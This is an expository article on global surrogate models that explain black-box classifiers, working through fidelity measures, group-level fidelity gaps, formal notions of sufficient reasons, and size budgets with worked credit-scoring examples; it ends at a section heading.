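# Global surrogate models as explanations of black-box classifiers: fidelity, sufficiency and the choice of a size budget

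## What a global surrogate is and how its fidelity is measured

Banks, hospitals and insurers use classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a few classes, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Some of these models are too complex for anyone to follow, such as a neural network with many thousands of parameters. Others may be simple, but the companies that own them keep them secret. In both cases, an outsider who gives the model f an input x learns only the class f(x) that it outputs. Such a model is called a black-box classifier.

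A global surrogate is a second model, g, that is simple enough to read and is trained to give the same outputs as f across the whole range of inputs, so that people can study g to understand f. The method is about thirty years old. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that queries a neural network and builds a small decision tree from its outputs. The tree's fidelity is how often it agrees with the network, and how far people should trust the tree as a description of the network depends on it.

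### Fitting a readable copy

To fit a surrogate, the modeller chooses a set of inputs, runs f on each, records the class, and fits a readable model to those pairs as if f's answers were the truth. To measure fidelity, the modeller runs both models on inputs not used in the fitting and counts how often they agree. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* explains the fitting using car insurance pricing as its example, and has the modeller compute f's predictions on a newly selected dataset.

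The main difference from ordinary machine learning is the labelling step. True labels are usually expensive or slow to collect (a lender has to wait to see who repays), but f can label any number of inputs for free. Craven and Shavlik used this in TREPAN to address a problem with ordinary tree learners, which run short of examples near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the data. Before choosing each split, TREPAN added generated inputs to the training examples until it had at least 1,000 in all to consider.

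Which models count as readable is partly a matter of convention, but a few forms recur. One is the decision tree, a flow chart of tests. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, show one for mortgage default. If the customer's credit score is above 748, the tree predicts no default. If the score is 748 or lower, the tree then tests for late payment, and predicts default if there are any days of delinquency and no default if there are none. This tree has three end points, called leaves, and a depth of two, which is the number of tests on its longest path.

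A rule set puts the same content into IF–THEN statements. The mortgage example needs only one rule: IF the score is at most 748 AND the customer is behind on payments, THEN predict "default". The rule set predicts "no default" for everyone else. People measure the size of a rule set by counting either its rules or the conditions in them.

Additive models instead sum a contribution from each feature. In logistic regression, the contribution is a weight times the feature's value, and the class depends on whether the total passes a threshold. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a fitted curve. Size is usually measured as the number of features with nonzero weights. Islam and colleagues warn that when features are correlated, their weights no longer separate one feature's influence from another's, even when the model uses few features.

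None of these counts measures readability directly. Craven and Shavlik conceded that comprehensibility was hard to measure and used syntactic complexity as a proxy. Different counts can also rank the same trees differently in size. TREPAN's trees may contain tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so Craven and Shavlik counted both internal nodes (the points where the tree applies a test) and symbols (the conditions listed in the tests). On a dataset of promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, TREPAN's trees averaged fewer internal nodes than those of C4.5, a standard learner that works directly from the data (9.2 against 11.2), but more symbols (23.8 against 11.2). In all their runs, Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete binary tree of depth four. A cap like this, fixed before fitting, is a size budget, and it is well defined only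 if the unit being counted is specified.

A local surrogate, unlike a global one, is meant to match f only near one input. A method such as LIME generates variations on that input and fits a weighted linear model to them. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of the region the surrogate's coverage. As coverage shrinks, a simpler model can reach the same fidelity, but almost any model fits a small enough region, so the result is eventually of little use. Fidelity is also tested only within this region, so a good score is no evidence about f elsewhere. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, compares the surrogate's predicted probabilities with f's on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius.

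### Fidelity and accuracy

For classifiers, fidelity is the probability that the two models put a random input in the same class:

fidelity(g) = Pr[g(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from D.

D is the reference distribution, the population of inputs over which agreement is to count. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* has a more general version, one minus the average loss between the two models' outputs, which comes to the same thing when a disagreement costs 1 and an agreement 0. Accuracy has the same form with the true label y in place of f(x), so it is Pr[g(x) = y]. Take an invented case of 100 loan applicants:

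| Applicants | Would repay | f | g | g agrees with f | g is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | yes | approve | approve | yes | yes |
| 25 | no | refuse | refuse | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | refuse | refuse | yes | no |
| 5 | no | approve | approve | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | refuse | approve | no | yes |

The surrogate g has 98% fidelity and 87% accuracy, while f has 85% accuracy. Thirteen of f's mistakes also appear in g, and they count towards g's fidelity. They should count, because an explanation of whom f turns away has to cover the ten good applicants it refuses, and g reproduces eight of those refusals. The two applicants whom g classifies correctly and f does not lower g's fidelity, and a model that predicted every repayment correctly would have a fidelity of only 85%.

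Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. With two classes, exactly one of f and g is right wherever they differ, so the gap between their accuracies can't exceed their rate of disagreement. The gap can be much smaller, though. On Craven and Shavlik's promoter data, the networks were 90.6% accurate and the extracted trees 87.6%, with a fidelity of 85.7%. Since they disagreed on 14.3% of test examples and their accuracies differed by three points, only the tree must have been wrong on 8.65% of examples and only the network on 5.65%. The tree was therefore right in about two fifths of the disagreements. On their heart-disease data, the accuracies were almost as far apart (84.5% and 81.8%), yet fidelity was 94.1%. Comparing accuracies is therefore a poor way to estimate fidelity.

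High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either, at least when the outputs are numbers. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate had an R² (the share of variance that a model accounts for) of 0.92 on the network's outputs. On the real costs its R² was only 0.67, below both the network (0.87) and a plain linear regression fitted directly to the data (0.78). Apart from sampling noise, a linear copy of the network can do worse than a direct linear fit only if the network's own errors have a linear trend, so the surrogate seems to have copied a systematic error. This is one dataset, and the task is regression rather than classification, but the mechanism is the same as in the table of loan applicants.

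When f outputs a probability, fidelity can also be measured by comparing scores instead of classes, which captures differences that do not change the decision. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) scored surrogates of 32 clinical models by R² and by the mean absolute difference in log-odds. That difference was 0.126 for the language model's surrogates and 0.186 for an analyst's. An error of 0.126 shifts the odds by about 13%, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into roughly 22%.

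### What one percentage hides

Suppose f refuses 5% of applicants. The smallest possible tree, a single leaf that approves everyone, then has a fidelity of 95%. This is higher than the fidelity of TREPAN's trees in three of Craven and Shavlik's four domains. But the single-leaf tree explains none of the refusals, which are presumably the decisions people wanted explained.

The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for each class that f assigns. The surrogate that approves everyone then scores 100% on f's approvals and 0% on its refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists per-class fidelity as a measure for imbalanced data and notes that the classes may come from either the true labels or f's predictions. They should come from f's predictions when the question is what f does. Poyiadzi and colleagues follow this approach, computing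 true-positive and true-negative rates that treat f's output as the truth.

If one wants a single number, a chance-corrected score is better than raw fidelity. Cohen's kappa, which statisticians devised for agreement between human raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is the rate at which two models with these class frequencies would agree if their answers were unrelated. For the surrogate that approves everyone, chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Compare a surrogate that, out of every 100 applicants, catches four of f's five refusals and wrongly refuses one of the other 95. Its fidelity is 98%, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa comes to 0.79. Three points of fidelity separate a useless surrogate from a fairly good one. Kappa still does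 not identify the class in which g fails, so the per-class figures are worth printing beside it.

### Agreement over which inputs

Change D and the score changes, though neither model does. Write p for the share of applicants that f refuses, a for agreement on its approvals and r for agreement on its refusals. Then

fidelity = (1 − p) × a + p × r.

If a recession raises p from 5% to 30% while a and r stay the same, the fidelity of the approve-everyone surrogate drops from 95% to 70%, and that of the better one from 98% to about 93%. In a real shift, a and r would probably change as well, because the new applicants also differ from the old ones within each class.

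The worst choice of D is the set of inputs used for fitting, because a tree with enough leaves can give each of those inputs its own leaf and agree with f on all of them. Held-out real data avoids this and is the usual choice. A third option is synthetic inputs, but much depends on how one generates them. When TREPAN needs extra inputs, it draws each feature from that feature's own distribution, subject to the tests higher up in the tree, and otherwise ignores how features depend on each other. With loan data, this would produce twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment. Craven and Shavlik used such inputs to build the trees but measured fidelity on real test examples. In a toy illustration, Poyiadzi and colleagues spread points evenly over the range of the data, though they say they would not recommend this in general. Each region then counts in proportion to its volume, even if no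 real case ever falls in it.

Unrealistic inputs can still be useful. An auditor who suspects that f misbehaves on rare combinations of features needs a D that contains many of them, because a score on last year's customers would barely reflect those cases. Whichever inputs are used, it is a mistake to report fidelity without specifying D.

To test fidelity under distribution shift, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate, and tested both on the extremes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in the middle range but 0.289 for the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour there. This is plausible, but R² divides by the variance of the network's outputs within the slice, so a narrower spread of predictions could account for some of it.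 In the highest-income tenth, fidelity stayed near 0.65, but the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did, whereas it had predicted them worse in the middle range. The network's predictions had moved away from actual prices, and the surrogate only partly reproduced that error.

### How many test inputs are enough

As the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) observes, most surrogates have to agree with the black box only on a finite set of instances. What such a set reveals about D as a whole is a sampling question with a simple answer. Let F be the true fidelity and F̂ the share of agreements on n inputs drawn independently from D. Hoeffding's inequality gives

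Pr(|F̂ − F| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Estimating the true fidelity to within two percentage points with 95% confidence means setting t = 0.02 and the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05. Solving for n gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 inputs. A one-point margin requires about 18,400 inputs, and a five-point margin requires 738. The bound holds for every f, g and D, regardless of the number of features or the complexity of f. This generality makes it conservative. If fidelity is near 95%, the normal approximation gives a requirement of only about 460 inputs for the same two-point margin.

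The bound applies only to overall fidelity and only if the surrogate is fixed before anyone looks at the test sample, and both conditions are easy to break. An explainer who fits a hundred trees and keeps the one that does best on the sample needs the bound to hold for all hundred, which raises the required sample from about 4,600 applicants to about 10,400. Fidelity on refusals alone is harder to measure. Among 4,600 applicants f refuses some 230, and on 230 cases the bound gives agreement only to within nine points. Narrowing that to two points would take about 92,000 applicants. A sample that large is easier to obtain because it needs no true labels, so a lender can run both models over its whole file of old applications.

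These guarantees apply to checking a surrogate that already exists. Methods that build a guarantee into the fitting are a separate topic, as is how much fidelity an explanation needs to be sufficient.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

The arithmetic for f's classes applies just as well to groups of people: a surrogate can match f well on average and poorly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, ran an early and fairly broad test. They took four standard datasets and trained two black boxes on each, a logistic regression and a neural network. They then explained each black box with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global surrogates (a GAM and a sparse decision tree). Half of each dataset went to training the black box, 30% to fitting the explanations, 10% to tuning them and 10% to the final test, with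 five repetitions. They report the average difference in fidelity between groups, and also the shortfall, meaning how far the worst-served group lies below overall fidelity. For the global surrogates of the neural network the results, in percentage points, were these:

| Data (people) | Prediction | Groups | Gap between groups: GAM / tree | Shortfall of worst group: GAM / tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
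| Adult (48,842) | income above $50,000 | 2 sexes | 2.4 / 3.4 | 0.8 / 1.1 |
| LSAC (20,427) | student passes the bar | 5 races | 7.3 / 7.4 | 13.5 / 11.5 |
| MIMIC (21,139) | death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 2.2 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Recidivism (6,150) | defendant re-offends | 2 races | 0.6 / 2.3 | 0.2 / 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the law-school data (LSAC) has a larger one, which may partly reflect the small sample. A tenth of that dataset is about 2,040 students, spread over five groups. For a group with 100 students in the test set, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of nearly 14 points, and picking the worst of five groups tends to select one that did badly by chance. But the GAM's shortfall varied little over the five repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.9 points), and Balagopalan and colleagues found the gaps statistically significant. The gap therefore seems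 real, though its exact size is less certain.

The worst-served group can be the majority. In the Adult rows, the shortfall is a third of the gap for both the GAM and the tree. With two groups, this can happen only if the worse-served group makes up about two thirds of the people.

Local explanations sometimes had larger fidelity gaps. With LIME on the neural network, the gap between the sexes in the Adult data reached 20.6 points. SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, because its outputs then match the black box's by construction, but gaps appeared when it used only a subset. Sparse trees also sometimes had larger gaps when they used fewer features.

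These gaps can make an audit wrong, as a small theorem by Balagopalan and colleagues shows. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference between two groups' approval rates under g, minus the same difference under f, equals the average of g − f in the first group minus its average in the second. For example, if f approves 80% of men and 60% of women, while g approves 80% of men and 65% of women, someone who reads only g will report a difference of 15 percentage points when the difference under f is 20. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so g may match f's approval rates while disagreeing with f about many individuals.

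Remedies had mixed success. Giving each group equal weight when fitting the tree did not reliably narrow the gaps. Training a fairer black box helped more, reducing the tree's fidelity gap on the law-school data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in AUROC, which measures how well the surrogate ranks the cases that f labels positive above the rest, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. In a related experiment on the intensive-care data, choosing features that carried little information about sex reduced the fidelity gap to 0.6 points or less, but AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for trees. The black box there predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a tree that never predicted death would have had about 97% fidelity. This is a real example of the majority-class problem, which can make a surrogate look fair as well as faithful.

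Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanation, to see how the fidelity gaps might affect decisions. Larger gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. The simulation's parameters came from user studies of a different task, and Balagopalan and colleagues call their assumptions strong.

Later work has mostly examined the local methods. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests whether explanations of language classifiers differ in faithfulness, complexity and robustness between sentences about women and sentences about men. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP were significantly less faithful for minority patients. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*,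 Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes of such differences by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and varying one property of the data at a time, with LIME as the explainer. When a group was under-represented in the training data, the gap in faithfulness between the groups stayed below two points. Concept shift, where the features relate differently to the outcome in each group, had the largest effect. As the shift rose from moderate to high, the gap grew from 3.7 to 27.6 points for one neural network and from 1.5 to 5.9 for another; the two differed in whether training included the group attribute. For logistic regression, the gap stayed under one point.

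The contrast with logistic regression suggests that the surrogate fails because a flexible black box can learn a separate rule for each group, and a simple surrogate then has to reproduce two rules with the capacity for one. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe the same failure for statistical models in general: when one subpopulation dominates the data, a single global fit leans towards it and can look good in aggregate while misrepresenting the rest. None of these studies includes the concept-shift experiment on a global tree, but the effect would probably appear there too, and be stronger in trees with fewer leaves.

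## When an explanation counts as sufficient

Fidelity alone does not determine whether a surrogate explains enough. A tree that matches f on 94% of inputs may be enough for a developer but useless to someone whose input is among the other 6%. Researchers apply the word "sufficient" to four different things: a whole surrogate, some of the features of one input, a fact about the classifier as a whole, and a score. An explanation can be sufficient in one of these senses and not in another, which is easiest to see by applying all four to one small classifier.

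Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, imagine a bank that looks at four yes-or-no features of an applicant: stable employment, high income, existing debt and a good credit history. In their example, the bank is certain to approve anyone who has stable employment and either both existing debt and a good credit history or neither. Suppose that f approves exactly these people. This rule is unrealistic, since it rejects debt-free applicants with good credit histories, but it is easy to analyse. It approves four of the 16 possible applicants, and income makes no difference. Let D give all 16 the same weight.

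### A surrogate within a tolerance

We call a global surrogate sufficient if it disagrees with f on at most a share ε of the inputs in D. This is a working definition, not an established term, though the condition is familiar. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) state it for decision trees with yes-or-no features and a uniform D, and measure a classifier's complexity by the depth of the shallowest tree that meets it.

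*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) scores rule sets by a similar count. For each rule, it counts the inputs that satisfy the rule but that f puts in another class, and it adds up these counts. The total equals the number of disagreements only if every input satisfies exactly one rule. An input that satisfies two wrong rules is counted twice. An input that satisfies no rule is not counted, so the method also has to reward coverage.

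At ε = 0 the surrogate must equal f everywhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls such copies faithful surrogates. It cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether one tree equals a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

For the bank, the smallest tree that equals f has five leaves and a depth of three. It refuses applicants who are not employed, then tests debt, then tests credit history on both branches. If ε is 12.5%, four leaves are enough, because the tree can refuse all employed applicants without debt and be wrong for two of the 16. If ε is 25%, a single leaf that refuses everyone is enough. Trees with two or three leaves do no better than the single leaf, because no pair of feature values makes approval more likely than refusal.

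So "refuse everyone" can be a sufficient surrogate, unless the explainer sets a separate tolerance for each of f's classes.

### Features that settle one decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know about one decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) explain single decisions with sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that fixes f's output whatever values the other features take. Other researchers call it an abductive explanation, or a prime implicant if every feature in it is needed.

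An approved applicant with debt has one minimal sufficient reason, of size three: stable employment, debt and a good credit history. A refused applicant with no stable employment, some debt and a poor credit history has two: no stable employment (size one), and debt with a poor credit history (size two). Both are minimal because neither would remain sufficient if a feature were dropped, so a minimal reason need not be the smallest.

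Exact reasons can also be very long. Blanc and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a classifier for which one feature settles the output 99% of the time, while only the full list of features settles it always. They therefore allow an error. For an input x, a set C of features is a reason with error at most ε if

Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where y is a random input. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use the complement of this error, the same-decision probability, which is 1 for an exact reason. Blanc and colleagues draw y uniformly, whereas Wang and colleagues draw it from the distribution of real data, and the choice can matter a lot. Take the approved applicant with debt, and keep only employment and debt as the reason. With uniform inputs the error is 50%. If 95% of the bank's employed applicants with debt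 have good credit histories, the error is 5%.

Wang and colleagues' final definition of a sufficient explanation includes no tolerance. Among all sets of at most k features, they choose one with the highest expected prediction, which is the average of f's output when the other features vary. Treat approval as an output of 1 and refusal as 0, and set k = 2 for the same approved applicant. The highest average for any two features is 0.5, and employment alone also reaches it. Wang and colleagues break ties in favour of the most probable set, so the sufficient explanation is "stable employment", even though it gives approval a probability of only 0.5. With k = 3, approval would be certain. They say they cap the number of features because a threshold on size is easy to choose.

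Their preference for expected prediction over the same-decision probability is better justified. The same-decision probability is NP-hard to compute even in simple cases, and it ignores how confident f is. Raising the expected prediction also raises a lower bound on the same-decision probability. For example, if f's scores are at most 1 and it approves at 0.5 or more, an expected prediction of 0.8 means that the same-decision probability is above (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%.

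Adding a feature can make a probabilistic reason worse. For example, suppose f refuses an employed applicant with debt and a poor credit history. With no features fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision 75% of the time. Fixing employment lowers this to 50%, because f approves half of the employed applicants. Fixing debt as well doesn't change it, but fixing all three features raises it to 100%. A search that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at the wrong set of features.

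### Reasons that hold for every input

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set S of features a global sufficient reason if it is an exact sufficient reason for every input. Formally, S must satisfy

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for all inputs x and z,

where (x_S; z_S̄) takes the features in S from x and all the others from z. For the bank, the smallest such set is employment, debt and credit history, with a size of three. It tells a reader that income never matters, but not what f does with the other features.

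Bassan and colleagues (2024) prove that f has only one minimal set of this kind, which contains every feature that can change the output for at least one input. A single input, by contrast, may have a huge number of minimal reasons. If a bank approved anyone with at least 10 of 20 favourable features, an applicant with all 20 would have 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each choice of ten. Because the unique set must include even a feature that matters for only one applicant in a million, it often ends up with nearly all the features, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) concede in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

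Calautti and colleagues use the same name for something else. Their global sufficient reason is a condition φ that guarantees a class c:

for every input x, if x satisfies φ, then f(x) = c.

The condition joins any number of comparisons with "and", and each comparison requires two features, or a feature and a fixed value, to be equal or unequal. A condition that no input can satisfy would qualify trivially, so Calautti and colleagues look for maximal conditions, which cover as many inputs as possible. For approval, the maximal condition is "stable employment, and debt equals credit history", which has two comparisons and covers all four approvals.

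No single sufficient condition covers all 12 refused applicants. "No stable employment" covers eight of them, and "debt differs from credit history" covers an overlapping eight. Both are maximal, since any satisfiable condition in this language picks out 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 applicants, and none can pick out 12. In general, one such condition guarantees that f gives a class but may not cover every case in which it does.

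The approval condition and the five-leaf tree both describe f completely, provided that everyone who doesn't meet the condition counts as refused. The condition is much shorter because its explanation language can express that two features are equal. An ordinary tree cannot test this directly, so it uses four leaves for the comparison. A tree with an equality test would need three leaves in all.

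The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues relaxes the requirement on feature sets so that only the average of the same-decision probability over all inputs must reach a chosen level. For the bank, the average is 62.5% with no features, 75% with employment alone and 100% with employment, debt and credit history. One feature is therefore enough for a required level of 75%, but three are necessary for 90%. Adding a feature to S never lowers the average, though it can lower the probability for a single applicant.

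The definition has a practical weakness when D is a finite dataset. If every applicant has a different exact income, fixing income leaves only the applicant in question, so income alone scores 100%. Grouping incomes into bands reduces this problem.

### Sufficiency as a score

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) treats sufficiency as a matter of degree and pairs it with a second property, consistency. Both apply to a system that attaches an explanation to each input. Consistency is the probability that two inputs given the same explanation also get the same class from f. Sufficiency also counts inputs to which the explanation applies but which were given a different one. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" because it "contains a zebra". The sufficiency of that explanation depends on every photograph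 with a zebra in it, including any that the system explained by a baobab tree.

Explanations can be consistent without being sufficient. Suppose the bank explains every approval by "has stable employment", refusals of people without it by "no stable employment", and all other refusals by "debt and credit history do not match". Everyone with the same explanation got the same decision, so consistency is 100%. But half of the people with stable employment were refused, so sufficiency is only 50% for each approved applicant and averages 87.5% over all 16 applicants. Measuring consistency alone would therefore not reveal whether a bank had picked a flattering reason after making the decision.

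In a surrogate tree, each input falls into exactly one leaf, and its explanation is the path to that leaf. Consistency and sufficiency are then equal. If f approves a share p of the inputs in a leaf, two random inputs from the leaf get the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is the average of this over the leaves, weighted by how many inputs each one holds. It is a different number from fidelity:

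| Tree for the bank | Fidelity | Sufficiency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 leaf: refuses everyone | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 leaves: tests employment, refuses on both sides | 75% | 75% |
| 4 leaves: also refuses employed applicants without debt | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 leaves: equals f | 100% | 100% |

Testing employment doesn't change fidelity, but it raises the score by 12.5 points because it isolates a group that f always refuses. The score depends only on how consistently f classifies the cases in each leaf, not on the class that the tree assigns there. If every label in the five-leaf tree were reversed, fidelity would be 0% but the score would still be 100%. If each leaf is labelled with the class that f gives most often there, the score lies between 2F − 1 and F, where F is the fidelity, by a result of Dasgupta and colleagues. A tree with 95% fidelity then scores between 90% and 95%.

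Dasgupta and colleagues also show that one can verify these scores from samples only if many inputs share each explanation. If each applicant gets a unique explanation, there is no second applicant to check it on. A tree with few leaves easily meets this condition, which is a reason to prefer small surrogates apart from their readability.

### From a faithful tree to reasons for individuals

Someone with a faithful tree would like to explain single decisions by reading the tests on an applicant's path as the reason for f's output. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) discusses a conjecture of this kind, that an exact reason computed on a surrogate should also be accurate enough for the complex model, and reports that past work had not shown this in practice.

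Lemma 2.1 of Blanc and colleagues gives a condition under which the features on an input's path through a tree form a sufficient reason for f's output. Here ε is the error allowed in a reason, and δ is the share of inputs for which the reason may fail. If the tree disagrees with f on at most a fraction εδ/2 of uniform inputs, then the path gives a sufficient reason with error at most ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. The number of features in the reason is at most the depth of the tree.

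The proof compares an applicant x with a random applicant y who has the same values for the features on x's path. Both reach the same leaf, so the tree gives them the same class. If f gives them different classes, the tree must disagree with f on x or on y. The tree rarely disagrees with f overall. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average, so at most a share δ of the inputs fall in leaves where the tree disagrees with f more than ε/2 of the time.

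With ε = δ = 0.1, the permitted disagreement is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005, so the tree needs 99.5% fidelity to guarantee reasons that are 90% reliable for 90% of people.

Counting leaf by leaf gives a slightly weaker requirement. Let q be the share of a leaf's inputs to which f gives the rarer class. If q is above ε, the path fails as a reason for every input in the leaf, and the tree is wrong on more than a share ε of them whichever class it assigns. If q is at most ε, the path fails only for the inputs in the rarer class, and the tree makes at least that many errors. So in every leaf, the number of errors is at least ε times the number of inputs whose reasons fail. The share of all inputs whose reasons fail is therefore at most the disagreement divided by ε. For ε = δ = 0.1, 99% fidelity is enough. At 95% fidelity, reasons could fail for up to half of all inputs, and at 90% they could fail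 for all of them.

These conditions are sufficient, but Blanc and colleagues do not show that theirs is necessary. A particular tree may do much better than the bound, depending on where its errors are. Suppose a tree has 90% fidelity and all its errors are in one leaf, which holds 10% of the applicants. The tree gives every applicant in that leaf the wrong class, but if f refuses them all, the path still determines f's output, so the reason is sound although the label is wrong. If the errors are instead in a leaf that holds 20% of the applicants and that f splits evenly, fidelity is still 90%, but the path gives no information about how f will decide for those applicants. Agreement within each leaf is therefore worth reporting for any tree that people will use to explain individual decisions.

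A leaf can be wholly wrong even though tree learners normally label each leaf with the majority class. They take the majority among the inputs used for fitting, and a leaf with few of those can easily get the wrong label for D.

The lemma covers the whole path, which may be longer than necessary. For the employed applicant with debt and a poor credit history, the five-leaf tree tests three features, although "debt with a poor credit history" is already an exact reason. Shortening is safe here because the tree equals f. When the tree differs from f, a shortened reason covers parts of several leaves, and the regions for different applicants overlap. The averaging step in the proof then fails because the same errors may count against many reasons.

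### Finding and checking reasons

How hard it is to compute the smallest exact reason depends on the kind of model. For one input, Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is easy for linear models, NP-complete for decision diagrams (a generalization of trees), and harder still for neural networks under standard assumptions. For global sets of features, Bassan and colleagues show in a 2024 paper that the problem is easy for decision diagrams and hard for linear models. It is also hard for neural networks, but less so than for one input. Uniqueness accounts for much of this difference. When only one minimal set exists, dropping superfluous features in any order leads to it, so there is no need to search through exponentially many alternatives. Calautti and colleagues find that checking one of their conditions is easy for linear models but hard for decision diagrams and neural networks.

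All of these results assume that the explainer can see inside the model. With query access alone, finding exact reasons is usually impractical, because confirming one can require trying every combination of the remaining features, about a billion for thirty yes-or-no features. A probabilistic reason can be checked by sampling. The explainer fixes the features on the path, draws the others at random, and counts how often f's output changes. As with fidelity, 738 draws are enough for a five-point margin. Blanc and colleagues include such a check in their algorithm, which finds reasons without building the full tree.

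Bassan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for the averaged version, a minimal global set can be found in polynomial time for any black box when D is a fixed dataset. The same task for a single input is NP-hard.

### Who sets the tolerance, and for what use

None of the definitions gives a value for the tolerance ε. If the bank chooses ε, it can pick 25% and present "refuse everyone" as a sufficient explanation of its decisions. It would be better for an auditor to set ε before seeing any surrogate.

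Agreeing on ε does not settle what the explanation is for. Suppose an applicant has no stable employment, and her debt and credit history do not match. "No stable employment" is an exact sufficient reason for the refusal, and no reason could be shorter. But if she finds a stable job, f will refuse her again because her debt and credit history still do not match, so a reason that correctly explains the refusal misleads her about what to change.

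Researchers score these two questions separately, and the scores can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that select or weigh the features of one input. One score, also called sufficiency, measures how much the model's support for its output drops when only the selected features remain. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those features are removed, and infidelity measures how badly the features' weights predict changes in the output. For the applicant above, "no stable employment" scores perfectly on sufficiency, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness if removing it means giving her a job. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

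They argue that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. A list of features may mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list alone does not show which. Better measurement cannot resolve this ambiguity, so someone has to argue for a criterion based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that US lenders must send when they deny credit, using a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among groups of features, and names the groups with the largest shares. Some choices in the procedure can be settled. For example, the notice should show where the applicant fell short, so the reference should be someone near the approval threshold.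 The proposal's illustration instead uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

How an explanation should treat interactions between features remains an open question. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 evenly, giving each interacting feature 2, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the applicant's log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use in her file were wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

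Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of single outputs, but it applies to global surrogates with little change, because a fidelity requirement also leaves open the choice of D, the value of ε, and whether ε applies on average or within each leaf. A developer looking for broad faults in f can reasonably accept an average over D. A denial notice concerns one person, and US rules require its reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. A surrogate with 99% fidelity does not ensure this for the 1% of applicants on whom it disagrees with f, because the reasons drawn from it explain a decision that f did not make.

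## Fix the size, then maximise fidelity

An explainer who insists on 99% fidelity may end up with a decision tree of several thousand leaves. It would meet the tolerance, and nobody would read it. Many researchers therefore settle the size first. They choose a limit k that they think a person can cope with, and then look for the most faithful surrogate within it:

maximise Pr[g(x) = f(x)] subject to size(g) ≤ k,

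with x drawn from D and g from the chosen explanation language. The problem always has a solution, because a single leaf fits any budget. As k grows, the best attainable fidelity rises or stays the same, since every tree that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

### The case for a limit

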